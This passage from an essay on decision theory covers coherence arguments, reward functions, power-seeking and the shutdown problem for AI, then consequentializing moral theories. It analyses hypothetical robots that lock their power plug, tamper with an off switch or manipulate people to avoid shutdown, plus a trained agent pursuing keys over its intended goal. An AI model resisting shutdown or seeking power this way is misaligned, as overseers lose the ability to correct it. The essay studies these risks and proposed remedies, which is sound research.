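Suppose player 1 thinks that "c and e" and "d and f" each have a probability of one half. Then a gives even chances of z1 and z2, and b gives even chances of z3 and z4. The chances would be the same if she instead gave "c and f" and "d and e" a probability of one half each, so preference-based consequentialism requires the same ranking of a and b under both beliefs. Perea shows that, without weak dominance, the average advantage of a over b must also be the same. Her preference for z1 over z3 plus her preference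 for z2 over z4 must therefore equal her preference for z1 over z4 plus her preference for z2 over z3, as a function w requires.

Perea proves that the notions also coincide in two kinds of game where a player may have more than two strategies:

- games in which every player observes all past choices
- games with only two players, each of whom remembers her own past choices and what she knew when she made them

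The argument for two strategies still works in these games because any chain of comparisons that returns to its starting point involves at most two strategies. In the three-player game, the chain through z7, z2, z8 and z1 involves three strategies.

Chess fits both descriptions, so either notion can be used there. Perea leaves open whether the notions can coincide in games that meet none of these conditions, and whether the theorems extend to other consequence structures, such as the one that includes what Barbara would have done.

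## Whether every behaviour maximises some utility function

Any cycle of preferences can be made transitive if the description of each outcome includes the alternative the agent rejected. In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used a more general construction of this kind against the common argument that a highly capable AI system would avoid incoherent choices, so it would maximise expected utility, so it would pursue goals in a way that could be dangerous. Shah replied that if outcomes are whole world-histories, anything an agent does maximises the expectation of some utility function U. The step from maximising expected utility to pursuing goals dangerously therefore needs another premise.

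### A utility function for a twitching robot

A policy is a rule that specifies an action after every possible course of events so far. For any policy, let the utility function U be 1 for histories in which the agent always does what the policy specifies and 0 for all other histories. An agent that follows the policy gets a utility of 1 whatever happens around it. No history has a higher utility, so the policy maximises expected utility.

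Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, applies this to a creature that just twitches on the ground. Suppose a robot can act up to ten times, and each time it can twitch or press a lever. Its policy is always to twitch. Someone will unplug it after its fourth action unless it has pressed the lever by then, which locks the plug in place. We can compare Shah's U with one that adds a point for every twitch:

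| | Always twitch | Press the lever once, then twitch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 if the robot only ever twitches, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 |
| One point for each twitch | 4 | 9 |

Shah's U gives the robot no reason to protect its power supply, because a robot that loses power after four twitches has still done nothing but twitch. A robot that maximised the number of twitches would lock the plug to keep its power on. Fernandez notes in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* that Shah accepts such a robot would be dangerous.

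So any sequence of actions is consistent with an agent maximising some U over histories. But we had to know the policy before we could write down that U, so it doesn't help us predict what the robot will do next.

### What the model can still rule out

When histories include the agent's own actions, two different actions can never lead to the same history. Hibbard points out that their prospects therefore share no outcomes, so an agent that violates independence can still choose between them. This also makes violations hard to observe, because independence compares prospects that share a part.

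We can observe more if we vary the agent's situation. Suppose a robot can press a red or a blue button, and a lamp then lights with a probability that we choose and the robot knows. The probability is the same for both buttons. There are four histories: the robot presses red or blue, and the lamp lights or stays dark. Suppose the robot strictly prefers red when the probability is 0 or 1, but strictly prefers blue when it is one half. No U on the four histories fits these preferences, because each button's expected utility at one half is the average of its expected utilities at 0 and 1. If red has the higher expected utility at both 0 and 1, it must also have the higher expected utility at one half.

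Shah's construction would work again if we added the probability setting to the description of each history. But this assumes that the setting matters to the robot for its own sake, and we would need a reason to believe that.

We also assumed that we knew the robot's beliefs. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) explains how behaviour in many situations can reveal an agent's beliefs if we know its utilities. In one example, an agent chooses between two treatments, and a hidden variable determines which one works. Suppose treatment 1 can cure only patients of type 1, treatment 2 can cure only the others, and the agent cares only about curing the patient. If it switches to treatment 1 when the proportion of type 1 patients rises above 0.4, then 0.4 times its estimate of treatment 1's success rate on type 1 patients equals 0.6 times its estimate of treatment 2's success rate on the others. So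 it thinks treatment 1 is 1.5 times as likely to cure a type 1 patient as treatment 2 is to cure one of the others.

Levine adds that we cannot recover both beliefs and utilities from behaviour without further assumptions. A robot might press the red button because it likes light and thinks the button turns the lamp on, or because it likes the dark and thinks the button turns the lamp off.

### The diner and the waiter

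Another way to make U rule out some behaviour is to define it only over final states. In *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, Byrnes illustrates this with a diner from a 2017 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky. The diner will pay a cent to swap onion pizza for pineapple, a cent to swap pineapple for mushroom, and a cent to swap mushroom for pineapple. She can keep swapping between pineapple and mushroom until she runs out of money.

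Suppose her U depends only on the pizza and the money she ends up with.

1. She pays a cent to swap pineapple for mushroom, so U(mushroom, one cent poorer) is greater than U(pineapple).
2. She pays another cent to swap back, so U(pineapple, two cents poorer) is greater than U(mushroom, one cent poorer).
3. So U(pineapple, two cents poorer) is greater than U(pineapple).

No utility function over these final states fits her trades unless she would rather have less money. To conclude that she is defeating her own purposes, Yudkowsky therefore has to assume that she cares only about what she ends up with and that she would rather keep her money.

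Byrnes points out that she may not care about pizza at all, and might just enjoy making the waiter run back and forth to the kitchen. If each trip is worth two cents to her, every trade leaves her one cent better off by her own standards. The trades are the same in both cases, but we could tell the two diners apart by offering to send the waiter to the kitchen and back for free, without changing the pizza. Only the diner who enjoys the running would care.

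### Remaining in control

Byrnes thinks some reasonable aims cannot be expressed as a ranking of final states. As an example, Byrnes sketches an AI that makes paperclips but is also corrigible, meaning it lets people shut it down or change its goals. The AI rates how well each plan fits two descriptions, "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips in the universe" and "the humans will remain in control", and combines the ratings.

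A ranking of final states can account for the number of paperclips but not for whether people remain in control throughout, because a plan could take control away from them now and return it much later. The final state could then be the same as if they had never lost it. A system that scored only final states would give no weight to the interruption, and would choose it if it produced one more paperclip.

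A commenter on the post thinks scoring histories is not enough either, because the ability to turn a system off depends on what would happen if someone tried. If nobody touches the off switch all day, the day may look the same whether or not the switch works, just as in Perea's game leaving quietly looks the same whether or not Barbara would have shouted.

Byrnes suggests ranking histories in which the system stops when someone presses the switch above those in which it keeps running after the press. The commenter objects that this requires only that pressing and stopping coincide. If the system also cares whether anyone presses the switch, it has a reason to manipulate people. Byrnes then proposes scoring the whole history, so that histories in which the system disables the switch or manipulates anyone get low scores.

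A further comment accepts that this could work without counterfactuals, but raises two problems. First, a complete history includes the system's own reasoning. If the best history is one in which the system follows a simple rule, a system that searches through many strategies and picks that rule has already failed to bring about that history. Second, if the laws of physics are reversible, a sufficiently detailed final state might encode the history that led to it. U could then give 0 to final states that appear in highly ranked histories and −1 to the rest.

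If this is right, a utility function over final states restricts behaviour only when we describe those states coarsely. The argument about the diner depends on a description that includes her pizza and her money but leaves out how tired the waiter is.

### Fernandez: the best way to predict a system

Fernandez accepts Shah's argument but thinks that maximising utility is still closely connected to pursuing goals. On this view, a system seems goal-directed to us if our best way of predicting it is to treat it as maximising the expectation of a particular U.

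One way of predicting behaviour can be better than another because it takes less effort. Asking what we would do in a chess program's position if we wanted to win is much easier than working through its code by hand. A method can also be better because it is shorter. A program that predicts the twitching robot only has to print "twitch" repeatedly. A program that modelled the whole world and searched for the action that maximised Shah's U would be longer and no more accurate. The length of a program depends on the programming language, but Fernandez notes that changing the language changes this measure by at most a fixed amount.

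Shah replied that if we use the test to argue that AI is dangerous, the same argument would apply to laptops. Many people find it easiest to predict their laptop by treating it as though it had a goal, but they needn't worry that it will take over the world. One reply was that the test should count a mouse as goal-directed without implying that mice are dangerous, and that danger depends on how powerful an optimiser the best model describes. Another commenter doubted that the test would help us assess a new design, because we would have to work out how the system behaves before we could tell whether a utility function predicts it well, and by then we could check directly whether it behaves dangerously.

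Fernandez's test explains why a chess program seems to have a goal and the twitching robot doesn't. Under this test, whether a system pursues a goal depends on how simple and useful the utility function U is, and the axioms of expected utility do not provide that information.

### Grace: pressure on incoherent preferences

Grace objects that Shah's argument is about what is logically possible, when we should be asking what is likely. The axioms can make some behaviours more likely even if they rule none out.

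Grace also distinguishes behaving in a way that someone could describe as coherent from having coherent preferences. For example, an AI assistant might buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrade to one for $7 that adds morning classes, and then save $1 by accepting evening-only access. The user now pays $6 a week and can't attend the morning classes. We could invent a U that ranks this sequence of purchases highest. But if the assistant's actual aims are a good membership and low spending, it is wasting money, so the assistant and the people who build or use it all have a reason to change how it weighs those aims.

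Grace expects such changes to leave an agent close to where it started. For example, suppose a creature is willing to trade either way when a red ball costs between ten and fifteen blue balls. It is more likely to settle on a price of twelve than to come to value one exact sequence of trades. With a settled price, it would also waste less and so have more effect on the world. Grace concludes that pressure towards coherence is probably also pressure towards pursuing goals.

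This conclusion depends largely on what the creature wanted at the start. It already cared about balls, which an agent can accumulate. An agent that started out caring about its own movements might become more coherent without becoming more interested in resources. The creature's range of acceptable prices also looks like Patricia's gap between two careers, and an agent can have such gaps without being forced into losses.

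The pressure to become coherent may also be weak. According to *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, a 2021 page by AI Impacts, this pressure can change an agent from within only if the agent can detect the inconsistency, the likely loss is large enough to matter, the prospect of loss motivates the agent to become coherent, and the agent can alter its own preferences. Grace observes that people still make Allais's choices after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution.

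### When U is a sum of rewards

So far, U has assigned a number to a whole history without any rule about how the parts of the history contribute. Many AI researchers add such a rule. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from numbers called rewards, which it receives as it acts. The usual value of a history is

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward at the first step and γ, the discount factor, is a number from 0 up to 1 that gives later rewards less weight. In the standard model, the reward is also Markov: it depends only on the current situation and not on how the agent got there.

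Requiring the reward to be Markov restricts what it can express. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, recall a theorem that Abel and colleagues published in 2021. Suppose we divide an agent's policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and look for a reward that gives every acceptable policy a higher value than every unacceptable one. In any finite environment of the kind they study, there is some division for which no Markov reward works.

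The problem arises for a robot that moves back and forth between two rooms, A and B, and turns left or right in each. We want it to turn one way in A and the other way in B, and we don't mind which. Let A(left) be the total discounted reward it collects for turning left whenever it is in room A, and define A(right), B(left) and B(right) in the same way.

- The two acceptable policies are worth A(left) + B(right) and A(right) + B(left).
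- The two unacceptable policies are worth A(left) + B(left) and A(right) + B(right).

Each pair adds up to the same total, so the two acceptable policies can't both be worth more than the two unacceptable ones. A utility function over whole histories can rank the acceptable policies higher by giving 1 to histories in which the robot alternates and 0 to the rest.

A reward can also do this if it depends on the past. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) uses rewards that may depend on everything that has happened so far, and gives the example of an agent in an office that has to do several tasks in a set order. Another solution is to include the robot's last turn in the description of its current situation.

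According to Abel and Ho, *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) proves that a Markov reward can represent an agent's preferences over policies if and only if those preferences satisfy the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms and a fifth, temporal γ-indifference. In terms of U, the fifth axiom requires that adding the same experience to the beginning of two futures multiplies the difference in value between them by γ. γ can vary from one experience to another.

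Under the fifth axiom, adding a day to the beginning of two futures can shrink the difference in value between them but can't reverse which one is preferred. A diner who likes variety breaks this axiom, because she prefers mushroom tomorrow if she has pineapple today, and pineapple tomorrow if she has mushroom today. Her preferences may still satisfy the other four axioms, so an expected-utility maximiser need not be maximising a sum of Markov rewards.

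Rewards can also encourage an agent to repeat a cycle of behaviour. Abel and Ho describe a runner who wants to finish a marathon in under four hours and, for motivation, also rewards herself whenever she beats the previous day's time. She can collect more of these rewards by repeatedly slowing down and speeding up again. To prevent this, she also has to penalise herself for getting slower. If the penalties match the rewards and she doesn't discount, the intermediate gains and losses cancel, and the total depends only on the difference between her first and last times, as in a U over final states.

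Abel and Ho list other ways to specify goals, including average reward, rules about the order of events, and rankings in which one aim has absolute priority. Many of them can express goals that Markov rewards can't. Markov rewards remain popular largely because they make it easy to calculate good policies.

An agent trained with a reward may not maximise that reward later. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys. In new environments with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. A U that describes this behaviour would have to value keys, although the designers wanted the agent to open chests.

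### Does a random U favour power?

Power is useful for many aims, so one might expect most utility maximisers to seek it. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tests this idea without assuming that U is a sum of rewards. The agent faces a finite decision tree with at least three final outcomes, and maximises the expectation of a U over those outcomes.

Tarsney chooses the agent's utility function U at random to represent ignorance about what the agent wants. The method must not favour any outcome over another or rule out any range of utility functions, and it must give zero probability to functions that assign every outcome the same value. An agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of prospects.

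Suppose a random agent can take path 1, which lets it choose between outcomes x and y, or path 2, which also offers z. If z is its favourite, it takes path 2. Otherwise the paths are equally good and it picks one at random. If ties between outcomes have probability zero, it takes path 2 two thirds of the time. Tarsney proves that whenever one path offers every prospect that another does and more, a random agent is more likely to take it. If the path also lets the agent improve on every prospect of the other path in every direction, the agent takes it with probability 1. It may then be willing to run some risk or give something up to get there.

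Survival fits this pattern if an agent that stays alive can always do nothing, and so get whatever prospect its destruction would have produced. Free information also fits, because an agent can always ignore what it learns.

These conditions are demanding, because most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others. Tarsney therefore considers a looser comparison, in which we may swap outcomes before checking whether one set of prospects contains the other. A random agent is at least as likely to take the path with more power in this sense, but may not be more likely. Suppose path 1 gives outcomes x, y and z with probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), while path 2 offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Path 2 has more options, but the agent prefers x to y half the time, and then it takes path 1.

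Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict the choices of every random agent. With four outcomes, suppose the agent can either remove one outcome, leaving the others with a probability of 1/3 each, or raise one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others with 1/6 each:

| Agent | Remove one outcome | Raise one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: one outcome worth 0, three worth 1 | 1 | 5/6 |
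| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The agent that is easy to please wants protection from the one bad outcome, while the agent that is hard to please wants a better chance of the one good outcome. Without knowing which kind of U is more common, we can't say which option a random agent would choose. We don't have this problem with absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome for certain, because no U ranks any other situation higher. An agent might still have to sacrifice too much to get it.

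If outcomes are whole histories that include the agent's actions, no two paths offer the same prospects, so Tarsney's results about paths that contain all of another's prospects don't apply. But an agent with a random U can still tend to keep more options open. In the robot's case, the plug stays unlocked in only one history, which is four twitches and then no power. In the other 960, the robot presses the lever at least once in its first four actions and gets all ten actions. If each of the 961 histories is equally likely to be the robot's favourite, the probability that it locks the plug is 960/961. The exception is a robot with Shah's U for constant twitching, which leaves the plug unlocked.

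This result depends on the assumption that all histories are equally likely to be the favourite. Tarsney does not claim that real AI systems will have anything like random utility functions, and also notes that an agent might care about its own actions and be averse to seeking power. If we know nothing about an agent's preferences, an aversion seems no more likely than an attraction, but we may know a good deal about a system trained for a purpose.

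Thorstad objects that an agent won't necessarily pursue power just because power would help it achieve its goals. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even with no risk of getting caught, because other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law matter too. Thorstad's U is lower for the history with the robbery, even though that history includes more money. To predict that an agent would disempower humanity, we would have to show that its U gives too little weight to everything this would destroy, as well as that power would be useful to it.

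### Histories of different lengths

Shutting an agent down usually reduces its power, so similar arguments suggest that many agents would resist it. Thornley proved a theorem to this effect in 2024. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) lists the theorem's six assumptions, which include transitivity and planning by reasoning backwards from the last choice. Another is that the agent is indifferent between histories that differ only in what it did when it could influence its shutdown. This excludes agents averse to tampering with the switch, such as the one Byrnes sketched. An agent whose U gives a low enough score to any history in which it tampers will leave the switch alone, even when running longer would produce more of what it wants.

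Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes a different solution, which is to train agents to have preferences only between histories of the same length, measured by when shutdown occurs. Suppose a robot makes one paperclip an hour and will run for either 10 or 20 hours, with a probability of one half each. It could spend an hour tampering with the switch, which would raise the probability of 20 hours to 0.9:

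| | Paperclips in 10 hours | Paperclips in 20 hours | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 10 | 20 | 15 |
| Tamper with the switch | 9 | 19 | 18 |

A robot that maximised the expected number of paperclips would tamper with the switch. Thornley's agent compares only runs of the same length, 10 with 9 and 20 with 19, so it leaves the switch alone. Thornley proves that such preferences, together with some other conditions, lead an agent to maximise expected utility while ignoring the probabilities of different run lengths. One drawback is that the agent also has no reason to give up anything to avoid an accident whose only effect would be to end its run early.

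No single U over all histories represents these preferences, because the robot has a preferential gap, like Patricia's, between histories of different lengths. Thornley's earlier essay *The Shutdown Problem* therefore presents the proposal as a way to use incomplete preferences.

*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) studies a way to train agents like this. The reward function penalises an agent for repeatedly choosing histories of the same length, which gives it a reason to choose between lengths at random. An indifferent agent could also choose at random, so to tell the two kinds of agent apart we would need to improve one of the histories slightly, as in Patricia's case.

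## Whether duties, rights and prohibitions fit the model

Thorstad's U assigns a lower utility to a history if it contains a bank robbery. Moral philosophers apply the same method to entire moral theories. To consequentialize a theory is to find a ranking of outcomes such that the theory permits exactly the acts with the best outcomes.

Having a utility function doesn't make an agent an ethical consequentialist, since the function represents her preferences, not her moral judgments. But if she wants to do her duty, her duties have to be expressible as a ranking of outcomes, which is easy for many duties and impossible for some.

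### A promise as part of the outcome

Suppose the doctor's one dose would certainly cure whichever patient gets it. Bob would gain fifty good years and Ann forty, but the doctor has promised the dose to Ann. If only years of life count, Bob should get it, but many people think the doctor should keep her promise.

*Consequentialize This* (Brown 2011) quotes James Dreier's recipe for such cases, which is to build whatever features of an act the theory treats as relevant into the consequences. We could count a broken promise as equal to the loss of twenty good years. Treating Bob is then worth 50 − 20 = 30 and treating Ann is worth 40, so the doctor keeps her promise. If Bob stood to gain seventy years, treating him would be worth 50 and she would break it. For a theory on which no benefit could justify breaking a promise, Dreier gives avoiding it absolute priority over everything else. As the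 case of Ann's scar showed, a single U cannot always represent such a ranking.

The recipe needs a broad idea of an outcome. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*, utilitarians tend to count only what an act causes as its outcome, but philosophers now usually count everything that would be the case if the agent performed the act, including the act itself, as a world-history does.

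Brown proves that the recipe does not work for every moral theory. If it did, ethical consequentialism would rule nothing out, just as Broome argued that transitivity rules nothing out when we may describe outcomes as finely as we like.

### Brown's theorem

Brown's model contains possible worlds and agents. A choice situation consists of an agent and a finite set of worlds, one for each act open to her. A moral theory picks out the permitted worlds in every situation. Brown calls the theory consequentialist if there is exactly one complete and transitive ranking of worlds such that, for every agent in every situation, the permitted worlds are the highest-ranked ones available. This is true of a theory if and only if it meets three conditions:

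- Agent neutrality: if two agents face the same set of worlds, the theory permits them the same ones.
- No moral dilemmas: the theory permits at least one world in every situation.
- Dominance: if the theory permits an agent x and forbids her y when both are available, it forbids her y in every situation where x is available.

Any theory with such a ranking meets all three. To prove the converse, Brown builds a ranking from choices between two worlds. World y is at least as good as x if the theory permits y when x is the only alternative. The ranking is complete because the theory permits at least one world in every pair. To show that it is also transitive, suppose that y is at least as good as x, and z is at least as good as y, but z is not at least as good as x.

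1. When only x and z are available, the theory forbids z and so must permit x. By dominance, it also forbids z when x, y and z are all available.
2. If it permitted y from the three, dominance would make it forbid z when only y and z are available. But it permits z there, so it forbids y from the three.
3. The same reasoning about x and y shows that it forbids x from the three.
4. The theory therefore forbids all three worlds, which is a moral dilemma.

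Dominance also ensures that the permitted worlds in larger sets are the top-ranked ones, and agent neutrality ensures that the ranking is the same for every agent. If the ranking also meets Debreu's condition, we can represent it with a utility function U.

Brown assumes that any agent could face a choice among any set of worlds, including worlds in which she never existed. He admits that this is unrealistic, and that more theories might qualify if we considered only choices that people could really face.

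### Good enough

Some people think morality asks too much if it always requires the best. A satisficing theory permits any act whose outcome is good enough. In Brown's example, a world is permitted if it contains at least 80% as much welfare as the best available world:

| Welfare in the available worlds | Least welfare permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 80, 120 | 96 | 100 and 120 | 80 |
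| 100, 80, 60 | 80 | 100 and 80 | 60 |

The theory permits 100 and forbids 80 on the first menu. Dominance then requires it to forbid 80 on the second menu too, because 100 is still available, but the theory permits 80 there. So no ranking of worlds can reproduce its verdicts.

Economists use a similar test, the weak axiom of revealed preference, to check whether a consumer's choices fit a ranking. In the version that allows ties, if she is willing to choose x from one set and y from another, and both sets contain both options, she must be willing to choose either option from either set. Dominance is logically equivalent to this axiom with "permitted" in place of "willing to choose". The satisficing theory permits 100 from the first menu and 80 from the second, so the axiom requires it to permit 80 from the first.

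The theory satisfies Sen's property α, which the guest with the apples violated. Removing options cannot raise the 80% bar, so a permitted world that remains available stays permitted. Adding options is a problem because it can raise the bar. If only 100 and 80 are available, the theory permits both, but adding 120 raises the bar to 96, so the theory forbids 80 while still permitting 100.

An agent with a utility function can still obey this theory perfectly by always choosing the world with the most welfare. Her utility function leaves out the theory's permission to choose something else, but this omission need never affect what she does.

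We could try to restore the fit by giving up completeness. One world would count as worse than another only if it had less than 80% of the other's welfare, and any world would be permitted unless it was worse than an available alternative. This gives the right verdicts on both menus, since 80 is worse than 120 but not worse than 100. Brown replies that the verdicts no longer determine a single ranking. For example, we could call two worlds with equal welfare equally good or incomparable, and the theory would permit the same acts either way.

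Dominance also excludes theories that let people make sacrifices. Suppose you have one aspirin and a severe headache, and a stranger has a mild one. Taking the aspirin yourself would relieve more pain, but most people think you may give it to the stranger. Ted Sider's self/other utilitarianism allows this. It ranks acts by how good they are overall and by how good they are for everyone except the agent, and it forbids an act only if some alternative ranks higher on both.

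Brown shows how this breaks dominance with three worlds, (1, 1), (0, 1) and (1, 0), where the first number is the agent's welfare and the second is another person's. If all three are available, the theory permits (1, 1) and also (0, 1), because the agent may give up her own welfare, but it forbids (1, 0). If only (0, 1) and (1, 0) are available, it permits both. No single utility function can express this theory, but a pair can, much as two functions described Patricia's view of her careers.

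### When every option is wrong

Suppose the doctor has promised her only dose to Ann and also to Bob, and a moral theory forbids breaking any promise. The theory then forbids everything she can do. No U can reproduce that verdict, because at least one of finitely many options always has the highest utility, and maximizing U permits that option.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two replies. Dreier accepts that consequentialism excludes such dilemmas, but finds theories that contain them implausible. Martin Peterson suggests a cyclic ranking, in which every outcome has another ranked above it, so every act is wrong. This ranking violates transitivity, so no utility function U can represent it. Brown agrees with Dreier that theories containing dilemmas are implausible, and thinks that excluding them is good for consequentialism. Philosophers disagree about whether dilemmas can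 occur, so a theory that rules them out makes a substantive claim.

### A separate U for each agent

Agent neutrality also rules out many familiar duties. Suppose the doctor can prevent two colleagues from breaking their promises only by breaking her own. If everyone uses the same ranking and the broken promises are equally bad, she should break hers, since one broken promise is better than two. Most people think she should keep her promise. The duty to keep promises is agent-relative, meaning that it gives each person the aim of keeping their own promises.

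We can represent this by giving each agent a separate U. Suppose it subtracts 10 for each promise that the agent breaks and 1 for each promise that anyone else breaks:

| | Doctor breaks her promise | Two colleagues break one promise each |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor's U | −10 | −2 |
| Either colleague's U | −1 | −11 |
| A bystander's U | −1 | −2 |

A doctor keeps her promise, although a bystander would prefer her to break it. A colleague who could choose between the world in which she keeps it and the world in which she breaks it would have to choose the second. Decision theory allows this because it does not require different agents to have the same utility function.

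Some duties also seem to be relative to times. Muñoz (2020), in *The Rejection of Consequentializing*, describes a villain who has sent a trolley towards five people and can now stop it only by pushing a sixth person to his death. Pushing would reduce the villain's own murders from five to one, yet it still seems wrong. Similarly, the doctor's U above would have her break one promise today to avoid breaking two tomorrow. To rule this out, today's U would have to give extra weight to promises broken today, and she would need a different U tomorrow.

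Brown thinks that a separate ranking for each agent gives up the central idea of consequentialism, that we all ought to maximise one thing, the good. He considers the reply that we all share one aim, just as two runners in a race both aim to win, although a different result would count as success for each. We could make this precise by ranking pairs of a world and a person. "The doctor breaks a promise, from the doctor's position" might then be worse than "two colleagues break promises, from the doctor's position".

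Too many rankings of this kind fit the same duties, so the duties don't pick out one ranking as the good. We could add 100 to every number in the doctor's row without changing what anyone ought to do, because nobody chooses between an outcome from her own position and an outcome from someone else's. Brown thinks that agent-relative theories direct different people to maximise different things, not that the theories are incoherent. An agent who cares about doing her duty can accept that and keep her U.

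### Howard's private outcomes

Howard, in *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View*, argues that one ranking for everyone can accommodate agent-relative prohibitions after all. Suppose Hans, Franz and Jens can each prevent the other two from killing only by killing someone himself. On the usual view of outcomes, a prohibition on killing leads to a contradiction:

1. Hans must not kill, so "Jens and Franz kill" is better than "Hans kills".
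2. Killing is always bad, so "Hans kills" is better than "Hans and Franz kill".
3. Jens must not kill either, so "Hans and Franz kill" is better than "Jens kills".
4. Killing is always bad, so "Jens kills" is better than "Jens and Franz kill".

The outcome "Jens and Franz kill" is then better than itself. Howard avoids this by distinguishing outcomes according to how an agent thinks of them when deciding. Hans compares "I kill" with "Jens and Franz kill". Only Hans can have the thought he expresses as "I kill", so Jens's "I kill" is a different outcome. We can now put all the first-personal killings at the bottom of a single ranking, so each man ought to refrain.

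Howard defends this use of "outcome" with a case in which Lois Lane can make one phone call to save the world and doesn't know that Clark Kent is Superman. She should call Superman, although calling Clark would bring the same person. If her choice depends on how she thinks of the person who would come, the value of a killing could likewise depend on whether she thinks of the killer as herself.

The reply to Brown is that agents who seem to face the same options actually face different ones. Similarly, two people with the same taste may order different lunches because their menus differ. If no first-personal outcome is ever an option for more than one person, Brown's condition of agent neutrality never requires two people to agree about such an outcome.

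This keeps the single ranking, but Howard's outcomes are no longer world-histories, because they distinguish Hans's thought "I kill" from a bystander's thought "Hans kills", and both describe the same history. Howard grants that putting the agent into the outcome is formally equivalent to putting the agent into the ranking, but argues that the difference matters because the first method keeps the ordinary meaning of "better". The choice of method doesn't affect whether such duties are compatible with maximising a U.

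### Prohibitions under risk

Brown's theorem concerns acts whose outcomes are settled. When outcomes are uncertain, ranking them is not enough to determine which act to choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* quotes an example by Frank Jackson. Jill, a physician, has three drugs for a patient's skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve it. Of drugs B and C, one will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but she can't tell which is which. The best outcome comes from B or C, but she should obviously prescribe A. A utility function explains this if it places death much further below relief than it places a cure above relief.

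This method works for duties with a limited weight but not for absolute prohibitions. Schroeder notes in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* that to recast an absolute prohibition on lying, each agent would have to assign infinite disvalue to her own lies. If the doctor does this for broken promises, any act with the slightest chance of breaking a promise has an expected utility of minus infinity. Nearly every act has some chance of breaking a forgotten promise, as Huemer (2010) points out in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, so nearly every act would rank as equally bad.

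Huemer considers three rules that a believer in absolute prohibitions might adopt. The first is to avoid any act that has a chance of violating the prohibition, but this would rule out almost everything she could do. A milder version is to minimise the chance of a violation and use other considerations only to break ties, but this violates continuity, as does the doctor's rule of always maximising the probability that Ann lives. The second rule is to apply the prohibition only when she is certain that an act would violate it, but then it would hardly ever apply. The third is to apply it only when the probability of a violation is above some threshold.

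Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, argue against probability thresholds for absolute prohibitions with the case of a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot the skier, and nobody knows whether he is doing it on purpose. Suppose killing an innocent person is absolutely wrong, and the prohibition applies only when the probability of innocence exceeds 5%. If the probability that the skier is innocent is 4%, shooting him is permissible.

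Suppose there are two such skiers on different slopes, each with an independent 4% chance of being innocent. An agent may shoot either one, whether or not she shoots the other. But shooting both is forbidden, because it carries a 1 − 0.96² = 7.84% chance of killing at least one innocent person, which is above the threshold. Huemer, who says that two rights don't make a wrong, finds this paradoxical.

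A threshold also conflicts with independence. Suppose an agent prefers a very beneficial act with a 4% chance of killing an innocent person to doing nothing. Now suppose a fair coin decides whether she gets the option she picks or a third prospect with an 8% chance of the same violation. The overall chance is 6% if she picks the beneficial act, which is forbidden, and 4% if she picks doing nothing, which is allowed. Her preference therefore reverses, which violates independence because both options are mixed with the same third prospect in the same proportion. So she can't be maximising the expectation of any utility function U.

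If she gave innocent deaths a large but finite weight, this problem would disappear. Suppose each life saved adds 10 and killing an innocent person subtracts 1,000. Shooting one skier is then worth 100 − 0.04 × 1,000 = 60, and shooting both is worth 120, so she may shoot either or both. But she would also kill someone she knew to be innocent to save 101 people, which an absolute prohibition was supposed to rule out.

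### Replies on behalf of absolute prohibitions

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch reply in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty* that these prohibitions protect individual people. Each skier has a right not to be killed if he is innocent, and shooting him has a 4% chance of violating that right. There is no further person, made up of both skiers, who faces a 7.84% chance of having a right violated, so they conclude that shooting both is permissible.

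Huemer uses criminal trials as an example. Elizabeth Anscombe held that it is always wrong to knowingly punish an innocent person. If a court convicts 1,000 people, and each has an independent 1% chance of being innocent, it will almost certainly punish at least one innocent person. Huemer infers that a prohibition like Anscombe's may rule out any useful system of criminal justice. The individualist view would help here because it allows the court to punish each defendant, given its 99% confidence in that defendant's guilt.

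But the reply doesn't help when the risks fall on the same person. Suppose the doctor considers two useful acts, each with an independent 4% chance of violating the same right of Ann's. Doing both carries a 7.84% risk of violating it, so the threshold again permits each act alone but forbids doing both.

Another approach limits the prohibition to harm that the agent intends. A pilot who bombs a military target may not know whether civilians will die, but he may know for certain that he isn't trying to kill them. Huemer objects that people can be wrong about their own intentions, as Smith and Jackson observe. His more serious objection is that someone who deliberately shoots a skier can be certain of his intention and still be unsure whether the skier is innocent.

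In *Deontological decision theory*, Barrington (2022) discusses the proposal to ignore sufficiently small chances of violating a duty. This would free people from worrying about promises they have almost certainly not made. But the proposal needs a cut-off, and many acts whose individual risks fall below it can together create a serious risk. The problem of the two skiers is therefore likely to return.

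Some followers of Immanuel Kant would reject the question. Schroeder points out that, for a Kantian, moral judgment may properly apply to the principle on which a person acts rather than to the result. That principle is either acceptable or not, so no act has a 4% chance of being wrong. But a Kantian still has to say whether "shoot a man who is probably a murderer, to save ten people" is an acceptable principle, and answering for every probability would again require choosing among Huemer's three rules.

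### What makes a recast theory attractive

Suppose we succeed in recasting a theory so that its verdicts match. Schroeder distinguishes three reasons for wanting to do so.

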